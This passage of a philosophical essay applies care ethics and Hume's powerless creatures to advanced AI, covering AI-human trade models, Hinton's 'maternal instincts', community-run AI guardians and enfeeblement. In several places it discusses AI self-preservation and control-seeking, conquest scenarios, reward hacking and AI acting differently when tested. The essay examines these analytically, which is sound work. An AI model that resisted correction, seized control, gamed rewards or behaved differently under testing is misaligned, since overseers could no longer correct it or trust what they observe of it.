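He also has a claim on Nadia. If she stopped coming on Thursdays without telling him, he could reproach her for letting down a friend who had done his part. A man who lives on charity can be hurt just as badly when it stops, but the giver can answer that she never owed it to him.

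Nadia also has a selfish reason to stay loyal, because otherwise she would lose a good critic. Aristotle thinks that rich and powerful people need friends most, because wealth is of little use without somebody to do good to, and the more of it they have, the greater the risk of losing it.

This last reason depends on what Walter's help is worth to Nadia. Becker's rule depends on what he is able to give, so the weaker partner can always settle his debts, but his return may not protect him. If Nadia hired a professional speechwriter, Walter's comments would take him as much effort as before and be worth much less to her. He would still have made a fitting return for the lifts, but she would have less to lose by ending them.

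A friend who gives admiration in return for help also has to keep finding something to admire, and may soon start to flatter. Silvers complained that people who live on others' kindness have to be submissive to get it. Aristotle's rule of returning honour for help could make that submissiveness the weaker friend's proper contribution. Walter avoids this only because Nadia wants the truth from him.

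### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume considers what we would owe to beings who had nothing to bargain with. He imagines a species that lives among human beings and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can't resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment, however badly they provoke it. Hume says that humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not bind us at all, and that they could have no rights or property. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and would keep only what we allowed them.

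The creatures have the feelings that go with injustice. *Hume on Resentment* points out that because they are rational, they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior position. But they had no part in making the conventions from which rights arise, and they don't benefit from them. For Hume, those conventions exist because they are useful to people who could otherwise harm one another, and the strong have no use for restraints on a power that never causes them inconvenience.

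One could read Hume as only explaining when people adopt rules of justice, without approving of the result. The creatures would be no safer on that reading. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) concludes that gentle treatment wouldn't protect them enough. Hume's humanity is a feeling that can extend to any thinking being, even a character in a play, but it seldom leads people to act for anyone outside a small circle of family and friends. Hume admits that people are "naturally very limited" in their kindness even towards them. He does treat some kindness as a duty. A father who lacks affection for his children should still look after them, and the rich should share with the needy. Towards most others, though, he considers kindness admirable without thinking a person wicked for lacking it.

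An example of Hume's, a little later in *Of Justice*, supports Zagorac. Hume writes that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine that they stood in this position, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So humanity, the feeling that was supposed to protect the weak, gave way along with the rules. Powerful groups also have an interest in believing that others are too weak to count, and the Europeans were wrong about the people they conquered, who could and did resist.

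Becker tried to show that reciprocity can do better than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 article in which he argues that even a "tough crowd" of selfish bargainers would provide for disabled people's needs, because they and those they love have such needs or probably will. This argument covers Ruth's stroke but, like other appeals to what may happen to us, it covers Joseph less well.

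Sean Aas proposes counting compliance with a society's basic institutions as a contribution. Many severely disabled people could then contribute just by following the rules. But compliance is valuable only from someone who could do otherwise, which is why Hume's creatures gain nothing by complying perfectly.

Hume wrote as a member of the stronger species and did not consider what would happen if something stronger than humans appeared, but his reasoning applies just as well to that case. If people could neither resist a superintelligence nor offer it anything, they would be in the position of the weaker creatures he described and could hope at most for gentle treatment.

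### Can someone be a friend without giving anything back?

The Dutch ethicist Hans Reinders avoids Hume's conclusion by denying that a friend has to contribute anything. His 2008 book *Receiving the Gift of Friendship*, quoted in a review by Steele, claims that people with profound intellectual disabilities "are people just like other people". Reinders thinks that philosophers exclude them by defining human beings through reason and will. He looks instead to God's friendship, a relationship that begins outside the person. *Friendship and change*, a 2009 blog post, quotes his conclusion that everyone is worthy of being chosen as a friend, because God chooses to be friends with us.

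In *Incontro spirituale. Il potere dell'inclusione e dell'amicizia*, Reinders (2025) credits rights for disabled people with bringing empowerment, self-determination and growing self-awareness, but he thinks rights aren't enough. A description of his book from CBHD, an American bioethics centre, quotes him as saying that disabled people must be part of other people's lives "not just by natural necessity but by choice". A law that gets Joseph into a cinema can't make anyone want to go with him. Church Life Journal's *To Be Befriended* reports that Reinders also sees a problem in the assumption that people will look after the profoundly disabled because it makes the carers better people.

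Kittay's daughter Sesha meets, or nearly meets, Aristotle's conditions for friendship. She responds gladly to the people who love her, and Noddings would call this reciprocity. Joseph, however, gives no sign of knowing who is in the room. Somebody may wish him well for his own sake and choose to spend every Saturday with him, but as far as anyone can tell, he doesn't know of this goodwill or return it. Calling this friendship stretches the word, though it is still care that somebody has freely chosen to give.

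Being chosen as a friend still has value. People whose only companions are scheduled staff can lack something that even good staff don't provide, and Reinders explains what it is better than most writers on care do. But the stretched kind of friendship doesn't include the protection that Walter has. Joseph may be worthy of being chosen and never be chosen, without anyone having broken a commitment to him.

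The word "friendship" can also hide who has the power. *Disability Care and the Limits of Friendship* raises this objection to Reinders and two other theologians, Stanley Hauerwas and John Swinton. It argues that caring for somebody always creates unequal power and influence, and that theologians who praise friendship in general terms can make this inequality hard to see. The paper also looks at L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. An assistant who thinks of himself as a resident's friend may feel that nobody needs to check on him.

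### Trade with a more capable AI

Some writers on advanced AI have tried to keep humanity out of the position of Hume's creatures by ensuring that both sides gain from peace. The most detailed proposal is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026). The paper considers AIs that are at least as capable as people, plan ahead and have different goals from ours. The law treats such an AI as property, so its owner can delete it, forbid it to make bargains and take whatever it earns. At present, then, the AI is closer than humanity to the position of Hume's creatures because it keeps only what its owner allows, though a capable one might be able to resist.

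Salib and Goldstein model the danger as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers are illustrative payoffs for one side.

| | If the other side attacks | If the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other alone, without trade | 0 | 3,000 |
| Trade 1,667 times, gaining 3 each time | 0 | 5,001 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. A treaty not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as the AIs grew more capable.

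Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then trade an AI some computing power for a vaccine, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. The gains accumulate with each exchange, and an attack would permanently end them. In their model, the total gain from peace slightly exceeds the gain from conquest after 1,667 exchanges.

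This peace is more fragile than it looks, for two reasons. First, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Peace therefore requires each side to believe that the other means to keep it, which resembles Aristotle's condition that friends know of each other's goodwill. Second, the calculation leaves out the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less to a party than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than it would gain by conquest.

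Salib and Goldstein draw encouraging evidence from human history, but from groups that could hurt one another and each had things the other wanted. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The game rests on a similar assumption, since both sides have the same payoffs. This suits the "moderately powerful" AIs the article discusses. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance.

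The scheme also requires people to keep having something to sell. At first they have resources, such as the computers that AIs run on, but they can sell those only once. After that they have their labour. People may stay better than AIs at some jobs for a while, but Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to run out eventually. They also discuss the possibility, which they call speculative, that AIs that learned from human writing might come to prefer human workers for certain tasks.

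They put more weight on comparative advantage, which even a worse worker can have. Alice, a lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so it could use all its computing power on primes.

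Whether the AI does better by employing people then depends on what it is short of. If it is short of chips, it can employ people without using any up, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, every person it employs uses some of that energy, so it would do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage either. Alice will never pay Betty more than the $500 she saves by hiring her, and an AI that could do a day's human work with two cents' worth of computing would have no reason to pay a person more than two cents for it.

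In a footnote, they mention that people might also have a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI values if the AI seized control. This would give people an artificial way to make their resentment felt, but it would also be a threat, and threats are a poor foundation for goodwill.

None of these contracts requires the parties to like each other. Aristotle would call the resulting relationship at best a friendship of usefulness, and he observed that such friendships dissolve when the parties stop being useful to each other.

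### Help that should end

A different proposal, called altruistic reciprocity, treats dependence as something to avoid. It responds to the worry that AI could gradually take away people's influence simply by making their participation unnecessary. On this view, a well-made superintelligence would measure its success by how much people's lasting ability to govern themselves had grown. It would aim to become dispensable and would withdraw as communities learned to manage without it.

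The test for withdrawal comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without private owners or central control. These communities tend to succeed when they have clear boundaries, rules that members help make, monitoring, and penalties that start small. The test is whether a community settles its own conflicts and governs its own resources, which is easier to observe than whether its members are unselfish. The superintelligence could step back once enough communities passed the test to keep the wider system stable.

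This assumes that people will still be able to run their own affairs and will want to. It doesn't assume that they have anything to offer the AI, so the "reciprocity" in the name is misleading: people might pass the AI's help on to one another, but they would return nothing to the AI. The proposal also fits communities better than it fits some of their members, because it treats lasting dependence as a failure. Kittay and MacIntyre regard such dependence as an ordinary part of life. Sesha will never stop needing help, and a helper that judged itself by her independence would either always count her as a failure or leave too soon.

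### Goodwill without a bargain

The Belgian anthropologist Paul Jorion abandons the idea of a bargain. In *AIs and humans*, he writes that human survival among superintelligences will depend more on mutual benevolence than on people's ability to impose rules on them. Above all, in his view, it will depend on whether AIs are disposed to feel an unbalanced but genuine form of *philia*, Aristotle's word for friendship, towards people.

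Jorion's essay is short and doesn't explain where this disposition would come from. The only thing it assumes people can offer is goodwill, which they could give however weak they became. That would meet half of Aristotle's first condition, and the AI's goodwill would meet the other half. The condition that each side know of the other's goodwill is harder to meet. A superintelligence could probably tell whether people wished it well, but people would have to judge its friendship by its conduct, and an AI that was only waiting for a better moment to act against them might behave as kindly as a friendly one.

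Even if the friendship were real, it would be closer to what Reinders offers Joseph than to what Nadia has with Walter, because the stronger friend would lose little by leaving. Jorion thinks the important question is why AIs would wish to care for people at all. Once people have nothing left that an AI wants, no bargain can give the AI a reason to care for them.

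## Should a superintelligent AI care for people as a parent cares for a child?

If no bargain can give a superintelligence a reason to look after people, its makers could try to build one that wants to. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed this at the Ai4 industry conference in August 2025. He said developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby.

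### A baby's hold over its mother

According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Hinton expects any smart AI that acts on its own to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doesn't think people should respond by trying to dominate it. Instead, he looks to the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Entrepreneur adds that he called such parenting the only good outcome and admitted that he didn't know how to achieve it technically.

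A baby is as powerless as the creatures Hume imagined, and he can't pay or punish his mother, but he has a remarkable hold over her. She gets up when he cries at three in the morning because she cares what happens to him.

"Controlled" is still too strong a word. The baby can make his mother act, but she decides what to do. She judges whether he is hungry or has wind, and she takes the scissors away even if he objects. Noddings similarly said that a carer's energy flows towards the other person, but not necessarily towards his aims. People in the baby's position would have the AI's attention but little say in its decisions.

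It is also debatable whether this is the only case. Patients direct surgeons who know far more than they do, and voters can dismiss governments full of experts. But surgeons and ministers obey partly because courts, employers and other citizens can make them. A superintelligence might be stronger than all of these together, so Hinton has some reason to set such cases aside. However, babies have outside protection too. Relatives and neighbours notice when a mother neglects her child, and the law can take the child away. Some mothers neglect their children, so Hinton's one example doesn't show that instinct is enough by itself.

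Hinton also gave a reason to expect the instinct to last. He said most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of it, because they wouldn't want people to die. If a mother were offered a pill that would free up her evenings but make her indifferent to her son, she would refuse it, because she loves him now and can see what would happen to him. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason not to rewrite itself into one that didn't.

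This is a good argument, but the instinct would also preserve developers' mistakes. If they meant the AI to care about people's welfare and it came to care about how cheerful they looked, it would resist correction for the same reason the mother refuses the pill. Developers would therefore have to get the instinct right before the AI is strong enough to defend it. Hinton's claim also covers only "most" AIs, so those that kept the instinct would have to be able to restrain those that lost it.

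### What Hinton said in autumn 2026

Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts his idea of AI as a mother with the obedient assistant most people imagine. He seems to have become less sure that the instinct would last. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once it could change its own code. He had no doubt that AI would need one. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that he told *The Telegraph* we should make AIs "so they really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast".

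In an interview with *The Atlantic* a month earlier, Hinton explained what he thinks is missing. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts that he imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But someone can understand what other people want without caring whether they get it, as a swindler does. Hinton said that AIs' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal they are given, and that people might be safer if that concern were human well-being.

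He then conceded that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people, simply because that is the way to get things done. Anna did this when she hid Ruth's shoes. The concession weakens the proposal, because a maternal AI of this kind would keep people alive but still be paternalistic.

Hinton doesn't want to rely on care alone. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to decide how securely developers must contain AI models capable of hacking, and to keep a register of escapes. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told *The Guardian*. Human parents usually recover from the mistakes they make with their first child, but if Hinton is right, people couldn't correct a superintelligent parent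 that turned out badly. They would need containment while they learned how to make a good one.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was not grounded in science. Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That is true, but Hinton is assuming the figure that Huang disputes. They are arguing about how likely the danger is, which doesn't settle whether a caring AI would remove it.

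### From rewards to preferences

Hinton may not know how to build a caring AI, but engineers have been moving towards one for other reasons. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes how researchers have changed the way they get machines to do what people want. At first, programmers wrote out the behaviour in code. With each later method, the person has to do less and the machine has to work out more.

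In reinforcement learning, a machine tries things more or less at random and learns to do whatever earns the most points. A person decides what earns points, which is harder than it sounds. In the 1990s two graduate students built a system to play football and gave it a fraction of a goal for taking possession of the ball. It learned to stand by the ball and vibrate its paddle, which counted as taking possession many times a second. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it left the course to circle a harbour where items worth points kept reappearing.

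Children find the same loopholes in rewards. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her forcing water into him. Christian points out that in families the carer sets the rewards, and that good parents use them only as a tactic. Under Hinton's proposal, the people hoping to be cared for would instead have to design the rewards that make the AI care for them as a mother would.

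In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches what a person does, infers what she is trying to achieve and adopts that goal as its own. Researchers at Stanford used this in the 2000s to teach a model helicopter stunts. Expert pilots flew the stunts by remote control, and the system worked out what they were attempting and learned to do it. Children of eighteen months do something similar when they see an adult with full hands and open the door for him. The machine has to help the person get what she wants, though, rather than come to want it for itself. If it sees someone reach for a cup of coffee, it should bring her the coffee.

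The next method needs only a person's opinion. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they couldn't describe in numbers or easily demonstrate. The robot moved at random while a person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked slightly more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot could do backflips. OpenAI then used the same method for language. It asked paid workers which of two answers they preferred, built a model that predicted their preferences, and trained a chatbot, ChatGPT, to produce answers that the model rated highly.

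Christian thinks these methods have brought the relation between people and machines closer to care, and he finds the clearest resemblance in the second. Powerful people usually make weaker ones serve their goals, but a carer instead takes on the goals of the weaker person. Christian takes this idea from a paper on how infants experience caregiving by the psychologists Ashley Thomas, Christina Steele, Alison Gopnik and Rebecca Saxe. The idea is close to Noddings's motivational displacement.

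The third method is less like care in that it trains a chatbot on many workers' choices, so the chatbot gives the answer that, in Christian's comparison, a focus group would most approve of. Noddings wanted the carer to attend to the particular pupil who hates mathematics, but a focus group has never met him. The group may also approve of an answer that sounds kind but does him no good.

### Helping people who have goals of their own

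Thomas, Gopnik and their colleagues add that care is more than adopting someone's goals. Christian gives several reasons. A person who can hardly move can't demonstrate what she wants, and carers often help in ways nobody asked for. A machine that adopted a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would help him gamble.

Christian suggests that good care begins with accepting people as they are. He illustrates the opposite with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds and houses everyone and treats their illnesses. Babies are examined at birth, and those likely to grow too strong are killed, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in the life the Machine provides. The Machine should instead adapt its care to the people it looks after. A superintelligence that judged itself by how contented people were could fit people to its care without killing anyone,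 by bringing up children to want only what it was ready to give.

Care should also give people the power to help one another and, where possible, to stop needing the carer. Parents normally do this, since a child who depends on them at five can leave home at twenty. A parent's power over a child is acceptable mostly because it ends. The comparison with a superintelligence fails here, because people would not grow up to be its equals. Christian recognises that care at the end of life can't lead to independence, but says that the carer can still prepare the person for an experience of their own. An old woman who decides how to spend her last summer may be a better model for humanity than a toddler, since she has a life and opinions that her carers didn't give her.

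Carers must sometimes refuse requests, and Christian lists four possible grounds for refusing. Suppose a man asks a superintelligence to bet his savings on a horse race.

1. The AI may have aims of its own, or its makers', that conflict with the bet.
2. The man's future self may be grateful that it refused.
3. The bet may conflict with something that matters more to him, such as keeping his house.
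4. Gambling may simply be bad for him, whatever he thinks.

The appeal to later gratitude works fairly well for parents because they can't entirely control what sort of adult their child becomes. It would be a poor safeguard with a superintelligence, because a persuasive enough one could make the man grateful for almost anything. The fourth ground gives the AI even more freedom, since it could overrule him no matter how long he disagreed. The third depends on what the man himself values, and he can correct the AI if it misjudges him. It resembles the drinker's arrangement with the friend who keeps the key to his cabinet. The first may justify refusing to help him hurt someone else, but not stopping him from losing his own money.

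### Many guardians instead of one mother

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the ethicist Caroline Green propose a different kind of caring AI, which they call the 6-Pack of Care. It builds on Tronto's phases of care and treats qualities such as attentiveness and responsiveness as requirements for how communities design and run their AIs.

In one of its examples, a city that has just flooded sets up a chatbot to help people apply for emergency cash. People can send voice notes or texts, or go to a kiosk. The system keeps each message in its original language beside a translation, and sorts the needs into categories such as housing, lost wages and medical care. It also keeps disagreements visible, such as renters and homeowners needing different proofs of loss. Everyone who writes in gets a link that shows how the city used their words, and a button to report that the city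 misunderstood them. The button serves the purpose of care-receiving in Tronto's account, because people who need help can say whether the help suits them.

The larger plan is for many such AIs, which Tang calls *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. Each would look after one place or task, with limits on its scope, its budget and how long it runs, so the guardian of a river would have no authority over the forest. People could inspect a guardian's work, challenge its decisions or leave, and a community could rewrite its guardian's rules in plain language, whereas a baby has no such power over its mother. The plan is closer to what Ruth needs, which is several helpers, none of whom can single-handedly keep her at home.

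Critics doubt that such limits would last. An AI without them, whether built on purpose or by mistake, would have a large advantage over AIs that stayed within them. Tang proposes making defence easier than attack, so that limited AIs gain more from cooperation than from conquest. That would work if people could arrange it, but the critics question whether defenders could hold off something much more intelligent than they are.

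Tang also separates the problem of making a single AI loyal from that of preventing conflict in a society of loyal AIs. The 6-Pack addresses the second problem, so it still needs a solution to the first, which is the one that worries Hinton. It adds a reason not to give all the power to one carer, even a loyal one.

Another worry is that a guardian with a community's values would remove anyone who disagreed with those values. Tang replies that the community could always change the rules. This helps the majority, but a girl who disagrees with everyone in her village needs the right to leave, and somewhere to go, much more than a vote on the guardian's instructions.

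### The appeal to dignity

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who did pioneering work on machine vision, rejected Hinton's idea at the same conference in 2025. ABC17 News quotes her as calling it "the wrong way to frame it" and asking for AI that "preserves human dignity and human agency". zhangxinyue (2025) gives fuller remarks, in which Li speaks as a mother, an educator and an inventor and says that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to, just because a tool is powerful.

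Disabled adults have similarly complained about being treated as children. But needing help doesn't by itself take away anyone's dignity. In Sesha's case, the trip down the corridor in a towel was the affront to her dignity. Li's objection therefore counts more against an AI that treats adults as babies than against depending on an AI. An AI could keep people safe and still ask them what they want.

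Hinton could reply that people must survive to have agency. Much of his disagreement with Li concerns what AI will become. Li calls it a tool, and a tool doesn't need to care about the people who use it. Hinton expects something with goals of its own that people can't control. If Li is right about the technology, Hinton's proposal is unnecessary and would give a tool authority it shouldn't have. If Hinton is right, Li's demand for responsible development still applies, but responsible developers would have to consider what goals the AI will pursue once they can no longer instruct it.

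Li's words "or choose" suggest that people shouldn't hand themselves over to an AI even willingly, which is a stronger claim than most defenders of agency would make. That seems too strict for a man who lets an AI manage his pension and can soon take back control, but it is reasonable if the choice can't be undone, especially if his grandchildren would have to live with it.

### An instinct is not a practice

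Care ethicists have a more specific reason to dislike the phrase "maternal instincts". Ruddick sees mothering as a practice, and a good mother keeps pursuing its aims even on days when she can't stand her child. An AI with only an instinct would have nothing to fall back on if the instinct weakened or misled it.

Maternal instinct also favours one's own children. A mother who would die for her son may push somebody else's son out of the queue for medicine. If one company's AI felt like a mother towards its customers, and another country's AI felt the same towards its citizens, the two AIs could fight a war to protect them. Hinton speaks of caring for people in general, but maternal instinct doesn't usually extend that far. Misericordia, which responds to anyone in urgent need, would be a better model in this respect.

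Hinton could accept all this and reply that he needed a short phrase for a motive that doesn't depend on getting something back. That would be a fair reply, because a carer can know every standard of good practice and still abandon the person who needs care, and Noddings thought that deliberate, ethical caring grows out of a natural impulse. An AI would need that motive to start caring, but it would also need good practice for its care to help anyone. Good practice includes finding out whether the help was welcome, which an AI convinced of its own love might think it could skip.

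### Could a machine care, or only act as if it did?

All these proposals assume that a machine can care about someone. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton's call for maternal instincts set off a dispute among cognitive scientists in June 2026. The headline frames the dispute as whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. Speaking at a conference in New York, Hinton had compared the coming revolution in our view of intelligence to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin.

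Being a text predictor doesn't rule out having steady aims. A chess program calculates which moves are likely to win, and it also defends its king in every game. The sceptical view is still appealing, because a system that has learned to produce a loving mother's words from many examples can produce a cruel mother's as easily. But whether an AI is a predictor doesn't settle whether it could reliably act for somebody's good. It may be more relevant to whether there is any feeling behind what it does.

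Hinton told *The Telegraph* that AI has "just as much subjective experience as we do". His evidence, as Landymore reports it, is a paper showing that AI changes its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested. He says that such an AI is aware of the test, and that being aware is much the same as being conscious. This argument moves too quickly between two meanings of "aware". A system can have information about its situation and use it without feeling anything, as a car does when it turns on its wipers in the rain. The behaviour shows that the AI can distinguish a test from ordinary use, but not that it has subjective experience.

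In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) assume that AIs are not conscious now and won't be in the near future. They hold that to care for someone, in close human relationships, is to be moved by concern for that person's well-being for its own sake. On this view, AI systems don't care, because they do helpful things only as a result of people programming them to.

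The answer also depends on what "care" means. A machine can do some of the labour of care, which might be enough for Bubeck but not for Held. An unfeeling machine wouldn't secretly wish a child dead, as the carer in Held's example does, but it wouldn't wish the child well either. Noddings requires the carer to be engrossed, so her definition would exclude the machine too. A lonely man might sincerely believe that his chatbot cares for him and be mistaken.

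Kittay's practical worry about inattentive carers applies less clearly to machines. As Earp and colleagues point out, an AI doesn't get tired, lose patience or burn out from too much sympathy. When Ruth called in the night and Anna was too exhausted to get up, an AI would have come at once. But Anna's attention is valuable to Ruth partly because Anna has so little of it to give. If an AI can attend to a million people at once, its attention doesn't show any of them that they matter to it in particular.

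For people's safety, whether an AI has feelings may matter less than whether it would keep acting for their good when it had to give something up and nobody could check. An AI might do this without feelings, and having them doesn't guarantee it, since some parents love their children but neglect them. The behaviour that persuaded Hinton that AI is conscious makes this harder to find out. If an AI acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, its kindness during a test is weak evidence of how it will treat people afterwards.

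If Hinton is right about consciousness, his proposal also has a drawback for the AI. He told *The Telegraph* that it is hypocritical to give intelligent beings like AI fewer rights than people have. Yet an AI designed to put humanity's needs first, and to want nothing else, closely resembles the mother Hoagland complained about, who has no claims of her own. Kittay's principle of doulia would require somebody to support this carer too, though it is hard to imagine what help the AI would need that people could give. If the AI feels nothing, the proposal doesn't have this drawback, but the AI then lacks much of what Held and Noddings meant by care.

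### The company behind the carer

Even an attentive AI usually has an owner. Earp and colleagues compare it to a nanny. Parents pay her and a contract limits what she does, but she may come to love the child. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will try to make the parting easier because they love the child too. A person who relies on an AI also depends on the company that provides it. But the company does not love its customers as parents love a child, and the AI has no affection of its own to sustain its care when the company's plans change.

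This has already hurt users of Replika, an AI companion. After the company behind it released an update, the companion no longer returned users' sexual advances. Some users were distressed and said the change had damaged a real relationship, and some thought it had harmed the companion too. The company may have had good reasons, but its users discovered that a stranger could change their closest confidant's character overnight. Companies can also start charging for conversations that used to be free, or switch the AI off.

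Providers could constantly remind users that the AI's kindness depends on a business decision, but Earp and colleagues think this would make some people feel that their friend doesn't really care about them. If the reminders are rare, people may confide in the AI because they think it has their interests at heart. People who run an AI on their own computers avoid part of the problem, since no company can change it without their consent, but few people could run a superintelligence at home.

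Earp and colleagues are writing about present and near-future systems, but their argument also bears on the motherly AI Hinton describes, if it is ever built. A company that could control this AI would have the sort of unchecked power over everyone in its care that Pettit calls domination, however gentle the AI was. If the company lost control, people would depend on the dispositions it had already given the AI, some of which might suit the company better than them. Earp and colleagues note that providers have an interest in keeping users engaged. An AI trained for this could look after people very well but discourage them from becoming independent.

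## Would being cared for by AI weaken people's own abilities?

Even an AI not trained to keep people dependent could weaken them, by doing so much so well that they stopped practising their own skills. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he worries that as machines take over more work, people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks the remedy must be cultural as well as technical, and that people would have to keep valuing "autonomy, agency, and ability".

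In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) quotes both phrases and shares the worry, but thinks Russell is wrong about what people stand to lose most. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, fears that the passengers would stop caring about anything. A woman who doesn't know how to run a power station can still care deeply about her garden, her choir and her sister. She would be worse off if she could run one but nothing much mattered to her.

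### Four skills

Rousse regards caring as a set of skills that people have to practise, and he describes four. An invented student called Maya can illustrate how they work.

Maya goes for a walk with no aim and notices that the river smells wrong. Rousse calls the ability to be struck by such things "receptivity" and compares it to falling in love, which happens before people work out whether it is worthwhile. An assistant that planned the most pleasant route for her would have kept her away from the river. Rousse makes a similar complaint about dating apps, which give people a ready-made menu.

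At first Maya can say only that something is off. After asking around and writing several bad drafts of a letter, she can say that the dairy upstream is dumping waste at night, and other people can now agree or disagree with her. This is linguistic articulation. One of Rousse's examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it. If an AI had written Maya's letter from her first vague remark, the letter would probably have been better, but she might never have found out what she thought.

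She then has to decide whether to start a campaign. It may fail, her friends at the dairy may stop speaking to her, and in six months she may care less about the river than she expected. She needs what Rousse calls commitment under uncertainty. An AI could explain the risks to her without weakening her capacity for it. But an AI that always recommended the safest course would advise her against the campaign, and after years of such advice she might not have the nerve to take risks like this one.

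The campaign also requires coordination. Maya has to ask her neighbours to take water samples, promise to collect them, and confront the man who forgot. Rousse thinks people build trust by making requests and promises, and by repairing the relationship when someone lets the others down. If everyone's AI assistants arranged the sampling among themselves, it would happen on time, but the neighbours would make no promises to one another.

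### Catering and caring

Rousse wants designers to move "from catering to caring". An AI caters to Maya when it just gives her what she asks for. It cares, in his sense, when it helps her keep up the four skills, for instance by asking what bothered her about the river before offering to draft anything. He builds on Christian and Gopnik's view that good care supports the other person's agency. He also thinks people's values grow out of activities like Maya's campaign. If an AI just found out what she valued and supplied it, she would stop developing new values through such activities, and the AI would keep working from her old ones.

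Catering is sometimes exactly what a person needs. The man whose assistant buttons his shirt in a minute would be late for work if the assistant turned this into an exercise. Elen, who lost her speech after a stroke, needs somebody to supply whole sentences. Rousse therefore needs a way to distinguish a struggle worth keeping from a mere nuisance. If the AI makes that judgement against a person's wishes, it is acting paternalistically, even if it aims to make her more independent.

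Rousse's idea of care also differs from that of the care ethicists, although he cites Noddings. It comes largely from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word *Sorge*, or care, for the basic character of human life. In this sense, people care about anything that matters to them. Rousse says such care is morally neutral, and that drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. For Noddings, caring means attending to another person and wanting to help, so a cartel boss's devotion to his business would not count as caring.

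An AI could therefore pass Rousse's tests by helping a gangster find his vocation. Rousse sees this and adds that ethical care must also respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and freedom from domination, but he says the subject needs much more work. Kittay's daughter Sesha raises a different difficulty for his list of skills. She can't put a concern into words or make a promise, but things clearly matter to her, including music and the people she loves. Rousse could say that receptivity is enough for that, but then a life in which things matter doesn't require the other three skills.

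### Three AI tutors

Rousse's paper is philosophical and reports no experiments. Researchers have mostly measured more basic abilities, such as school mathematics, and three randomised trials of AI tutors produced very different results. The trials took place in Sierra Leone (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026), in Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*, 2026) and at the University of Maryland (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, 2026). The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

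| | Google, Sierra Leone | Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Liu and colleagues, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | 53 year groups in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
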